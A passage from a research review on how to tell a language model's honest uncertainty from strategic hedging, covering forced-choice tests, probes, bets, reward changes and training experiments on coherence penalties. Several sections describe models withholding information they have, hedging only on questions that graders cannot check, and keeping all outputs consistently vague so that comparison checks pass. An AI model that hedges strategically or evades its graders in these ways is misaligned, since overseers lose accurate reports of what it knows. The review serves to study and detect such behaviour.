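If a forecaster answers "possible" to both a question and its negation, the answers fail when the word is converted to the average probability people assign it, with a violation of 0.070 on the logarithmic arbitrage metric, but pass with the models' average, where the violation is about 0.0004. The informative pair, "likely" and "unlikely", would fail with people's averages although the forecaster has done nothing wrong. A grader who uses a language model to translate the words into probabilities would therefore reward a system for calling everything possible.

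Petridis and colleagues presented the words on their own, but a model grading a real answer would also see the claim. They cite earlier work by Belem and others, in which models assigned the same expression a higher number when they treated the accompanying statement as true. The effect was much smaller in people. A model grader's number may partly reflect its own judgment of the claim, as with human readers of intelligence reports.

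A model may also interpret uncertainty words correctly but use them badly. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had models attach uncertainty words to their answers, then converted the words into numbers using a table of how people interpret 115 expressions. In seven of eight tests with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, both now old, the numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. In the eighth, which tested GPT-4o on school mathematics, they did worse than chance. Duan and colleagues propose learning separate values for each model's words from its past answers. A developer could then read "very likely" as 60% if the model is right 60% of the time when it uses the phrase.

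### Which remedies needed outcomes

Kent discovered that "serious possibility" was vague by asking the people who wrote the estimate what probability they meant. He didn't need to wait to see whether anyone attacked Yugoslavia. A grader could similarly test a chatbot by showing its answer to several readers and measuring how much the probabilities they infer from it differ. Graders can also require a fixed vocabulary, a deadline or a definition of the event without knowing the outcome. These measures expose vague wording and stop a forecaster from reinterpreting a prediction later. But an answer passes if every reader agrees that it means 50%, regardless of how much its author knew about the question.

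All the evidence on whether forecasters were committing to too little depended on knowing outcomes. Mandel and Barnes needed outcomes to find that intelligence analysts were underconfident, and Friedman and colleagues needed them to show that fine distinctions between estimates carried information. Duan and colleagues similarly need to know the correct answers to learn how informative a model's words are.

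Tetlock's tournaments, too, penalised hedging by scoring forecasts against outcomes, so the organisers chose questions that would resolve within the study. Intelligence agencies can't always choose such questions. If nobody ever learns whether a country had a secret weapons programme, an analyst can write "roughly even chance", comply with Directive 203's vocabulary and never receive a bad score.

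## Telling honest uncertainty from strategic hedging

An analyst who writes "roughly even chance" may be hiding a firmer view or may not have one. The same is true of a language model that answers 0.5, but a grader can ask the model the same question a thousand times in fresh conversations, read its internal activity or retrain it, none of which is possible with an analyst.

### Four causes of a 0.5

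A model may give a noncommittal answer because the event is unpredictable, like the toss of a fair coin. It may lack information that some people have, such as which of two small villages has more residents. It may have the information but be unable to express it as a probability. Or training may have rewarded it for withholding information it has, which is strategic hedging.

A model that misreports its uncertainty may be unable to state it accurately, rather than hedging strategically. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) used a language model to simulate the choices behind a demand curve, and found that the model's stated choice probabilities differed from those implied by its choices. A model that answers in words may also use words that readers take to mean a different probability from its own.

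| Cause of the 0.5 | Right answers when forced to choose | What would improve the stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable event | About half | Nothing available beforehand |
| Missing knowledge | About half | More information |
| Knowledge the model can't express | More than half | Training in stating probabilities |
| A reward for withholding | More than half | Training without that reward |

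A model that can't express the information it has is still hedging, because it commits to less than that information supports, but no reward caused the hedging. A single answer can also have several causes at once.

### Forced choice

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 for each of 200 yes-or-no questions. The grader then makes it pick a side on each, and 140 picks are right. Guessing would get 100 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1, so 140 is about 5.7 standard deviations above chance. The model had information that its stated probabilities left out. If it had given 0.7 for the side it picked, its Brier score would have been 0.21 instead of 0.25. Rounding to the nearest tenth can't explain a gap this large, because a model that rounded 0.55 to 0.5 would get only about 110 right.

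The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but 200 questions about one election might all depend on the same result. A habit of answering yes would also produce 140 right picks if 140 of the answers were yes, so the grader should replace a random half of the questions with their negations. If the model's stated probabilities vary between runs, the questions it happened to rate 0.5 will include some it usually rates 0.7, so the grader should average several runs before selecting questions. A model that reasons before answering may work out something new when told to choose, so it should do the same reasoning before both answers.

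Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, provide data for a similar test of abstention. They gave GPT-4o, now an old model, 1,000 factual questions with four options each. When it had to choose, it got 63.7% right. They then added an option to abstain and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. With these changes, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%.

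GPT-4o probably knew a good deal about the 566 questions it declined in the second round. It must have answered at least 203 of them (36%) correctly in the first round, even if it was also right then on all 434 questions that it answered in the second. That minimum is weak evidence, because blind guessing would get 25%, and a model that ruled out only the wrong option that was always unrelated to the question would get 33%. The more likely figure is about 60%, which assumes that GPT-4o's answers were mostly the same in both rounds.

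This doesn't make the abstentions dishonest. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence, estimated from its output probabilities, was about 77%. That would be the right threshold if the penalty for a wrong answer were a little over three times the reward for a right one, and the prompt had told it that it was better to be "safe than sorry". A reader who saw only the abstentions would still have lost the information.

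### Changing the stated reward

The probability a model reports should depend on the evidence, not on the reward for the answer. If a grader changes only the stated reward and the model's reported confidence changes, at least one of its answers didn't match its actual confidence.

*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) describes a small test of whether the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B hedges more when the prompt praises caution than when it praises competence. The questions were calculations with definite answers, such as finding the day of the week for a date. The model hedged in 3 or 4 of every 24 runs when the prompt praised caution, and in 1 of 24 when it praised competence. The difference is in the expected direction, but the counts are so small that one this large would arise about one time in six even if the praise had no effect.

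Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They told ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the penalty for a wrong answer, and varied it from 0.1 to 100 points. Neither the models' stated confidence nor their rate of abstention changed much. An honest forecaster's confidence would also stay flat, because a penalty doesn't change the chance of being right. But an honest forecaster who took the penalty seriously would abstain more as it rose. Since the models didn't, they may have ignored the penalty, in which case their steady confidence isn't evidence either way about their honesty.

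A null result on this test can't rule out strategic hedging. A model may have learned to hedge because hedging earned reward in training, and a sentence in the prompt may not undo that habit.

A positive result can also mislead, because models respond to tone. *Nudgeability* (2026) reports the effect of inserting expressions of confidence or doubt into a model's reasoning before it decided whether to answer a problem itself or use a tool. Across 18 experiments with open-weight models, the median difference in tool use was 20.6 percentage points. The problems on which a model changed its behaviour were only weakly related to those it couldn't solve alone. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), cues about attitude raised models' reported confidence and weakened its link with their output probabilities. A prompt that praises caution may similarly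 change a model's answers without the model weighing any reward. A better design would keep the descriptions of the cautious and confident answers the same across prompts and swap only the points they earn.

### Repeated answers

If a model gives a different answer each time someone asks it a question, it should sound unsure. If it always gives the same answer but says it has no idea, it may be hedging. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned this into a score. They sampled 20 more answers to each question and defined the model's confidence as the share that did not contradict its original answer. Decisiveness was the probability that a reader would give the answer, judging only by its wording. The score for a single claim is

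$$1 - |\text{decisiveness} - \text{confidence}|.$$

An answer scores 1 − |0.5 − 0.95| = 0.55 if 19 of the 20 samples support it but its wording suggests only 50% confidence. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5 when its scores are averaged evenly over all levels of confidence. Gemini Ultra, GPT-4 and three other models of the time scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt because they never hedged. When the prompt asked them to express uncertainty, they started to hedge, but often on the wrong answers, so the best result was 0.70 and only one other exceeded 0.6.

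Those models are long out of date, but later work found the same mismatch. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) report in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* that models still either didn't hedge or used hedges that didn't reflect how much their repeated answers varied. Fine-tuning the models on their own answers, with suitable hedges added, improved the match without changing how often they gave each answer. This suggests that much of the mismatch came from an inability to express uncertainty. *MetaFaith* (2025) adds a rank correlation between confidence and decisiveness, which can identify a model that hedges too much everywhere but still hedges most where its answers vary most.

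The test assumes that variation between answers reflects the model's uncertainty. The grader therefore has to sample answers to the question itself rather than ask for a probability, because a model trained to say 0.5 will say 0.5 every time. Yona and colleagues left refusals out of the score, so a model could decline every awkward question without lowering its score. A vague answer would also count as fully confident if none of the repeated answers contradicted it.

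Reasoning complicates the comparison further. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model may therefore reach a confident answer in one run and report that confidence honestly, even though other runs would have reached different conclusions. The grader can avoid this confusion by sampling several continuations of the same piece of reasoning.

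A model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, asked multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When a model gave the same wrong answer in every order, all their measures of confidence stayed high, between 0.65 and 0.89. If such a model hedged in words, this test would count the hedge as a fault, even though it would help the reader.

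### Readings from internal activity

Xi and colleagues also compared stated confidence with a probe fitted to the model's internal activity at the point between its reasoning and its answer. They fitted the probe using 10,000 trivia questions with known answers and tested it on four sets of factual questions. Its expected calibration error was 5 to 38 times smaller than that of the models' stated confidence. On one set of questions about named people, places and things, the error was 0.529 for Qwen3-14B's stated confidence and 0.014 for the probe.

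They then trained the model to state the probe's confidence estimates. They sampled 20 answers to each training question, replaced the confidence stated in each answer with the probe's estimate, and discarded answers whose wording no longer fit the new number. After fine-tuning on 10,000 of the remaining answers, the model's calibration error on the three question sets it hadn't trained on fell from 0.542 to 0.113. The same training without the replaced numbers only lowered the error to 0.522. A variant that used the probe's average estimate for each question lowered it to 0.099.

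The original model was overconfident rather than hedging, but this shows that a model can have usable information about its own accuracy that its stated confidence leaves out, and that training can teach the model to report it. When Xi and colleagues used the model's actual success rate on each question as the training target, the error fell only to 0.227. They think this is because a model can learn to report what its internal state already contains, but can only memorise the rest.

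However, the probe learned from correctness labels, so it may have found only features that tend to accompany right answers, rather than anything the model uses as a belief. It was good at identifying which questions the model could answer but weak at choosing between answers to the same question, where it did about as well as taking the most common one.

A probe can also detect the model's willingness to commit to an answer instead of its knowledge. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Each model then chose whether to show its answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUC. In Gemma 4 31B, internal activity just after the answer, before the model was told about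 the choice, predicted the choice with an AUC of 0.94 but correctness with an AUC of only 0.66.

A probe's training target matters because a reward for hedging might make a model less willing to commit to an answer without reducing what it knows. A probe trained to predict what the model says would then reproduce the hedge, whereas one trained to predict whether answers are correct could reveal that the model is hedging, but only if correctness labels are available.

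A direct intervention avoids some of this ambiguity. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues added or subtracted a pattern of activity associated with confidence while Gemma 3 27B answered questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at one extreme and 7.0% at the other. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the share of all questions it got right rose from about 20% to about 50%. The extra answers were right about half the time, twice the rate of blind guessing, so the model had been able to answer many of the questions on which it abstained.

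A probe that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model is ignorant. Damani and colleagues fitted a probe to the final layer of a model trained in the ordinary way, and it barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.55. The confidence stated by the model they trained with calibration rewards had an AUC of 0.69.

### Bets and decisions

A model's stated probabilities are more believable if it also acts on them. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 prompts per case, three about how likely something was and 13 requiring a decision. Without using the actual outcomes, Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number for each case from some of the answers, interpreted it as the model's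 degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of that predictive performance. If these models had been acting on firm beliefs while stating vague probabilities, the stated probability wouldn't have predicted their decisions so well. Weaker models were less consistent, and often required a higher probability when a decision was presented as a bet than when the same payoffs appeared in another form. This might reflect risk aversion rather than a different belief.

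The choice of bets limits what this experiment could detect. A model that accepted a bet gained r points if the event happened and lost one point if it didn't, so it should accept when its probability exceeds 1/(r + 1). With r set at 2, 4, 9 and 19, the thresholds were 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A model should therefore accept all four bets whether it believes the probability is 50% or 90%. To catch a model that reports 50% but believes 90%, a grader would need a bet with a threshold between the two, such as one that risks three points to win one, which is worth taking only above 75%.

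Asking models to bet on their answers can draw out a firmer view, even with play money. In a pilot described in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models staked an invented currency on their answers. Answers backed by 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, and those with the smallest bets were much less reliable, a difference that a plain yes would not have shown.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, used outcomes to check whether models have information that their stated probabilities leave out. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. A model could defer, but then had to give the diagnosis it would choose if it couldn't. If the stated probability reflected all the model's information about the patient, adding the decision to it shouldn't improve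 predictions of the true diagnosis. Adding the decision did improve predictions in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. It reduced prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, the strongest model, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

Some of this improvement may come from noise. If a model's answers vary between conversations, two readings of the same belief will predict the outcome better than one, even if the model is hiding nothing. Averaging many stated probabilities before adding the decision would show how much of the improvement remains.

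### A hidden sample with outcome labels

A grader who knows some outcomes can score the model on those questions without revealing which they are. This exposes shrinkage fairly quickly. If events the model rates at 0.6 happen 80% of the time, about 40 out of 50 will happen instead of the 30 its forecasts imply, a difference of nearly three standard deviations.

Labels alone can't show whether a model that assigns 0.5 to every claim is hedging strategically or is honestly uncertain, because either could explain its lack of resolution. The grader also has to get a firmer answer from the model, through a forced choice, a bet or a probe, and score that answer.

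When only some questions have labels, a model that can tell which ones do can hedge on the rest. One defence is to include questions that look impossible to check but aren't, such as the result of an experiment that a laboratory has finished but not published. The grader could also tell the model in some runs that someone will check its answer next month, and in others that nobody ever will. An honest forecaster would give the same probability in both. Neither defence works if the model can tell which questions are truly uncheckable and ignores what the grader says about checking, because it can then hedge only on questions that have no labels.

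### When there are no outcomes at all

Most of the tests can still produce evidence of some kind without outcomes.

| Test | What it can show without outcomes |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | Whether the model keeps picking the same side, but not whether it is right |
| Changed reward | Whether the reward moves the stated probability |
| Repeated answers | Whether the wording matches the variation between answers |
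| Internal activity | What a probe trained on other, labelled questions predicts |
| Bets and decisions | Whether they imply a firmer probability than the stated one |
| Hidden sample | Nothing |

These results can show that a model commits more firmly in one setting than in another, but not that the firmer commitment is informed. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 but, when forced to choose, answers yes to every question with an even number of letters. It will pick the same side each time a question is repeated, but it is withholding no useful information, and 0.5 is the better answer.

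A model could also hedge in all its outputs, by stating a probability of 0.5, betting as if it believed 0.5 and choosing sides at random. It would then pass checks that compare its outputs with each other. Training on coherence alone might encourage this if the checks covered bets and choices as well as stated probabilities. A developer should therefore keep some of these measurements out of the reward.

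A probe might still detect the missing information, but only if what it learned on labelled questions applies to unlabelled ones. Xi and colleagues' probe, trained on trivia, remained fairly well calibrated on other factual questions. On competition mathematics, it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer accurate. Nobody can check whether a similar probe works on questions about events in 2035 until those events are resolved.

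### Why intent needn't be shown

Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent. Proving that a model intends to mislead would be even harder, but a grader can show that information is being lost without proving intent. In the forced-choice example, anyone who relies on the stated 0.5s gets a Brier score of 0.25, while the model's choices would support a score of 0.21. That 0.04 difference is the same whether the model can't express what it knows or has learned not to.

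The right remedy depends on the cause of the hedging. Xi and colleagues' method might be enough for a model that lacks practice in stating probabilities, but if the reward for hedging stays in place, further training could bring the hedging back. A developer can check whether the reward is responsible by training two copies of the same model, one with the reward and one without, and giving both a forced-choice test. If they choose equally well but only the rewarded copy keeps giving probabilities of 0.5, the reward caused the hedging, regardless of what the model was thinking.

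## What training experiments show about decisiveness

Dragonevskiy came close to that comparison by training copies of the same model with and without a penalty for incoherence. Some of the penalised copies stopped giving useful answers. His experiments are the most direct evidence on the question, but he worked alone and used models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, very small by current standards. His test statements followed fixed templates on topics such as capitals, mountain heights and invented people.

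### Before training

Dragonevskiy measured incoherence mainly with two quantities, each of which can be at most 0.5. Negation profit is |p(A) + p(not A) − 1|/2, the amount a bettor can guarantee per unit staked. Cross-format profit is |p₁ − p₂|/2, where p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities for the same statement posed as a Russian yes/no question and as an English true/false question.

The researcher had decided in advance to drop the project if every model's median incoherence, pooled over several kinds of check, was below 0.05. All four models scored 0.024 or less. But when he looked at the checks separately, he found large violations that pooling had hidden. The smallest model's median negation profit was 0.47 in the Russian format, close to the maximum. He then set new criteria before training anything.

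Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfectly coherent about capitals and people's ages, but its median profit was 0.43 on mountain heights and 0.48 on river lengths. A profit of 0.43 means that two related answers were inconsistent by 0.86, which is possible only if both were close to 0 or 1. So the model was confidently contradicting itself, probably on the topics it knew least about. Moving those answers to 0.5 would have made them more honest as well as more coherent.

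### Training against a bettor

In his first training experiment, Dragonevskiy trained eight copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 1,000 steps each. He trained four of them only to answer yes-or-no questions about real facts. The other four got the same training plus a penalty equal to the two betting profits. The table also includes his second experiment, in which he added a calibration anchor. The chain questions give a series of comparisons and ask what follows from them, and guessing gets about half of them right.

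| | Untrained | Facts only | Facts and penalty | Facts, penalty and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | n/a | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Median negation profit | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Mean cross-format profit | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| New facts right | 55% | 86% | 79% | 85% |
| Chain questions right | 72% | 95% | 70% | 91% |

The penalty cut negation profit about a hundredfold, but the averages in the third column combine very different runs. One run stayed accurate, scoring 86% on facts and 98% on chain questions. Two runs fell to chance on the chain questions, and the average implies that the remaining run scored about 84% on them. The failed runs either answered 0.5 throughout or gave consistent but unfounded extreme answers, as described earlier.

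These runs collapsed even though all of them were also trained on labelled facts. The spread between runs was small enough that none can have scored below about 70% on new facts. The labels therefore seem to have prevented collapse on the kind of question they covered, but not on the chain questions, which had no labels. Even on facts, they may have only partly prevented it. Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 an answer falls, so a model that answered 0.51 and 0.49 could still get a perfect score.

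### Adding the anchor

In the second experiment, Dragonevskiy labelled the same statements that the betting penalty covered and left statements about invented things unlabelled. He gave the anchor, the squared-error term described earlier, a weight of 0.5.

Eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability. Of the other two, one had deteriorated and one missed the required 85% on chain questions by only one point. Accuracy on facts was 85%, compared with 83% in ten new control runs without the penalty or anchor. Accuracy on chain questions was 91%, compared with 94% in the control runs. Neither difference is larger than the variation between runs.

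The anchor was probably the main thing that prevented collapse, but Dragonevskiy changed two other things at the same time. He reduced the weight of the betting penalty from 1 to 0.3, and every 200 steps he tested the model on separate labelled facts and coherence checks, keeping the best version. That selection rule would discard many collapsed versions by itself. Four runs with the anchor and the original penalty weight did well, so the lower weight wasn't essential. Runs with the selection rule and the penalty but without the anchor would show how much the anchor contributed, but he has none.

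When the model was trained with the anchor but without the penalty, median negation profit was 0.118, compared with 0.282 in the control runs, and cross-format profit didn't improve. Labels alone therefore didn't make the model coherent, and it didn't stay informative when trained with only the penalty.

In a variation on the second experiment, a small neural network learned to choose the bets. It received four genuine opportunities and four decoys without being told which were which, and it learned to place 75% of its stakes on the genuine ones. The language model it trained matched the earlier runs on coherence and got 84% of facts right, but it got only 73.5% of chain questions right, about the same as before any training. Dragonevskiy blames the instability of training two networks against each other. The low chain score may also be a milder case of the earlier failure, since the chain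 questions again had no labels.

### Larger models and the missing measurement

With Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty and anchor together reduced median negation profit from 0.118 to zero, but one of four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts. Halving the penalty's weight produced two healthy runs, and raising the anchor's weight from 0.5 to 0.8 produced two more. The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, where five of six runs were stable and accuracy on facts rose from 78% to 82%.

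Dragonevskiy reports decisiveness scores only for the untrained models. Among these, Qwen2.5-7B combined low pooled incoherence with near-maximal confidence. Even its tenth-percentile score was at least 0.70 on every kind of check, and a score of 0.70 corresponds to a probability of about 95% for one side. For the trained models, his evidence that the successful runs stayed informative is their accuracy.

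Another of his figures suggests that those runs ended up very confident. The trained Phi models had a median negation profit of 0.0000076, which means that the probabilities of a typical statement and its negation added up to within 0.000015 of 1. A model answering near 0.5 would have to match the log-odds of its two answers to within about 0.00006 to get that close, while a model answering near 0.9999 would only have to match them to within 0.15. The Phi models therefore probably answered most pairs with near-certainty. If they were equally certain about new facts, of which they got 82% right, their Brier score would be about 0.18, worse than the 0.15 they would have scored by stating 82% confidence every time.

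### Correcting forecasts without training

Paleka and colleagues' system, ArbitrageForecaster, leaves GPT-4o-mini unchanged and corrects its answers with the repair method described earlier. It doesn't guarantee coherence, because it keeps only one corrected answer from each group. If the model gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for three successive rewordings of a question, the corrected answers to the first two are about 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree.

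Applying the correction up to four times brought further gains. Negation improved most, followed by Paraphrase, and ExpEvidence improved least. Correcting for Negation and Paraphrase together improved both. But results on checks outside the correction improved no more reliably than accuracy did, so coherence on the chosen checks was a poor predictor of either.

The main results don't include a measure of confidence, but the formula implies how confidence should change. For a negation pair, the corrected log-odds are the average of the log-odds implied by the two answers. A forecaster that gives 0.9 to both an event and its negation therefore ends up at 0.5. Averaging can't increase the average distance from even odds, and it lowers confidence most where the two answers imply opposite conclusions about the event. That seems reasonable, because a forecaster that confidently contradicts itself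 probably doesn't know the answer.

### Training on outcomes

Chandak and colleagues instead rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and measured its coherence afterwards. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles and 2,000 from the forecasting platform Metaculus, then tested it on Paleka and colleagues' questions about events up to 2028.

| Check | Arbitrage metric before | After | Change |
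|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Cond | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

(The main text of their paper gives an overall improvement of 44%, which doesn't match these detailed results.)

The model may have learned to give generally lower probabilities to "yes". Lowering every probability by the same proportion would reduce violations of And and Consequence, which are inequalities, but it would make the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to less than 1. A forecaster who gave 0.38 to both would have a negation violation of about 0.06. The average sum across such pairs would show whether this happened. Dragonevskiy's control runs had a similar problem. Training on facts alone raised their negation profit, so learning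 the right answers doesn't reliably make a model's answers consistent with each other.

The choice of reward strongly affected how often the model abstained. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only their version of the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. Adding a point for a correct answer reduced this to about 4%. In the earlier example of a guess with a 10% chance of being right, the extra point raises the highest expected reward from 0.01 to 0.11 but doesn't change which stated confidence earns it.

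In one of the paper's examples, the model "learns to hedge". Asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff, it first answered South Korea with 85% confidence. Later in training its confidence in that answer fell to 60%, and it finally answered China with 30% confidence. The correct answer was India. This looks more like honest uncertainty than hedging, because the news articles the model had been given didn't identify the country and so couldn't justify 85% confidence.

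In another example, about a weather forecast, the model reasoned explicitly that a high number would give it a better Brier score if its answer was right, and a low number would if its answer was wrong. It then wrote, "I need to be honest about my confidence", and settled on 60%. Under a coherence penalty alone, similar reasoning could have led to 50%.

Training on outcomes can also make forecasts too extreme. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training can drive predictions toward 0% or 100%, and treats this as a likely sign that the model is no longer searching and reasoning properly. One possible cause is that the model sees the same resolved questions many times and memorises the outcomes, which makes certainty the best answer. The paper suggests remedies such as stopping training early.

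### Matching the model's other answers

Some researchers train a model to be consistent with other things it has said or done. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B to simulate flips of 100 named coins with different biases. They told the model the biases of 50 coins. They then trained it to state the biases of 40 others, rewarding it according to how likely its own simulated flips would be under the bias it stated. On the remaining ten coins, the R² between stated and simulated biases rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score for always stating the average bias.

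Hedging scores lower than accurate reporting under this reward. If the model's coin lands heads 80% of the time, stating 0.8 gives an average reward of −0.50 per flip, while stating 0.5 gives −0.69. This comparison holds the flips fixed. If training instead changed the flips to fit a stated bias of 0.8, the model would do best by producing heads every time, for a reward of −0.22. The same measure of agreement can reward either accurate reporting or false certainty, depending on which answer the model can change.

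Pres and colleagues also trained the model to describe how it handles sensitive requests. A vague rule could fit almost any behaviour, so they had several AI judges with conflicting ethical outlooks decide whether each response complied with the rule. After training, another model could use the rules to predict refusals 92% of the time, up from 36%, so the rules had become more informative. Training the model's behaviour to match its rules cut its failures on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5% without substantially increasing refusals of harmless requests.

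Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with each earlier answer visible. A coherent model's probabilities may move after each answer, but they shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities drifted for about the first five answers, then settled. Training against the drift reduced it without lowering accuracy, and calibration improved. A model would also show no drift if it always gave every option the same probability or was always certain. The stable accuracy and better calibration make a complete collapse into either extreme unlikely, but we can't tell from them whether confidence rose or fell.

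Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) checked for collapse in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. Their models judged whether a conversation broke any of 57 rules, answering yes, no or unsure. Gemma-4-31B's verdict on all the rules together often disagreed with its verdicts on individual rules. A judge that always said "unsure" would have been perfectly consistent, so the researchers prevented this by rewarding agreement with single-rule verdicts from a frozen copy of the original model. "Unsure" earned a reward only where those verdicts supported it.

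After training, inconsistency fell from 71% to 38% of cases, and the model still used all three answers. It changed 36% of its verdicts on the full list but only 4% of those on single rules. This is good evidence that training for consistency needn't make a model noncommittal. It doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, because the training target was the model's own earlier judgement. If the model wrongly flagged each rule 2% of the time, independently of the others, it would have a 68% chance of flagging an innocent conversation for at least one of 57 rules, and training would teach it to repeat that mistake confidently.

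### A consistency reward that encouraged vague reasoning

*CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to hedging by vague wording. The researchers trained small models on multiple-choice exams in law and medicine. When they rewarded only the final choice on legal questions, the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted that choice rose from 7% to 31%. They therefore added a second model to check the reasoning against the choice and penalise mismatches. It also penalised reasoning that didn't make clear which options the trained model endorsed.

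The full method first rewarded the model for discussing the options one by one, and only later for consistency. When Lin and colleagues skipped the first stage, responses became much shorter and more often gave a general argument without assessing each option. They concluded that the model was avoiding penalties by leaving less to contradict. A weaker checker, which caught 40% of contradictions instead of 94%, also led to more superficial reasoning.

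Both versions used labels to reward correct final answers, but the labels didn't cover the reasoning. With the first stage, 94% of responses to legal questions were consistent, compared with 69% under the ordinary reward. Final answers were slightly less accurate in law (56.4% against 58.5%) and more accurate in medicine (66.2% against 63.6%). The full method also included rewriting some of the exam questions, so these differences don't isolate the effect of the consistency reward.

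### Majority votes

Another way to train without labels is to sample many answers to the same question and reward those that match the most common one. This often works well. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026; unrelated to the Core metric for factual claims) reports that it raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points across seven models and five benchmarks.

The usual failure here is overconfidence. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that this reward drives the probability of the most common answer toward 1, whether or not it is right, and reports that accuracy eventually collapses. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes how a mistaken consensus can reinforce itself until the correct answer disappears.

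Taking more samples doesn't help if the model's most common answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this error from sampling error, where the majority in a small sample differs from the model's most common answer. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time. A vote among five samples picks the right answer about 32% of the time, but a vote among 65 picks it only about 5% of the time. Training on the larger vote rewards the wrong answer more often because that vote is more likely to match the model's most common answer.

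The proof holds whatever the most common answer is. If a model replied "I don't know" more often than anything else, the same reward would train it to abstain every time. The benchmarks consist mostly of problems with definite answers, which models normally attempt, so this form of hedging has little chance to appear.

### Comparing the objectives

The table sorts the experiments by what they rewarded and whether anything tied the answers to the truth.

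| Objective | Tie to the truth | Change in coherence | Change in decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting penalty (Dragonevskiy) | Labels on separate facts | Much better | Two of four runs collapsed, to 0.5 or to extremes |
| Betting penalty with anchor (Dragonevskiy) | Labels on the penalised statements too | Much better | Not reported; accuracy mostly held |
| Corrected forecasts (Paleka and colleagues) | None | Better on the corrected checks only | Not in the main results; the formula implies less extreme answers |
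| Accurate forecasts (Chandak and colleagues) | Outcomes | Better overall, worse on negation | Depends on the reward: "Unknown" in 40% or 4% of samples |
| Stated bias matches own flips (Pres and colleagues) | Labels for half the coins | Better | Stated biases became more informative |
| No drift in repeated answers (Kim and colleagues) | None in the consistency term | Better | Direction unclear; calibration improved |
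| Agreement with single-rule verdicts (Liao and colleagues) | None; frozen copy of the model | Better | All three verdicts remained in use |
| Reasoning matches final choice (Lin and colleagues) | Exam answers | Better | Vaguer reasoning without the first stage |
| Majority vote (*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*) | None | More agreement | Toward certainty, right or wrong |

The form of the answer seems to affect decisiveness as much as the presence of labels does. Models became more certain when they chose among fixed answers and were rewarded for matching the majority. Models that could adjust a probability or leave out part of their reasoning also gave some less committed answers. This pattern is tentative because the experiments differ in model, subject and training method, and Dragonevskiy saw both extremes from a single objective.

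In a cleaner test, researchers would train copies of a current model, each with a different penalty for incoherence. They would measure each copy's sharpness before and after training, using questions whose outcomes they know but have kept out of training. They could then see whether the copies became less decisive and whether that reduced their resolution. They should also give the copies new information, because a model could learn to be coherent by ignoring it. Andrews and Sarkar found that naming the company behind a stock made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent, and adding a news headline made them much less so. A penalty for incoherence might therefore teach a model to give the same forecast regardless of the headline.
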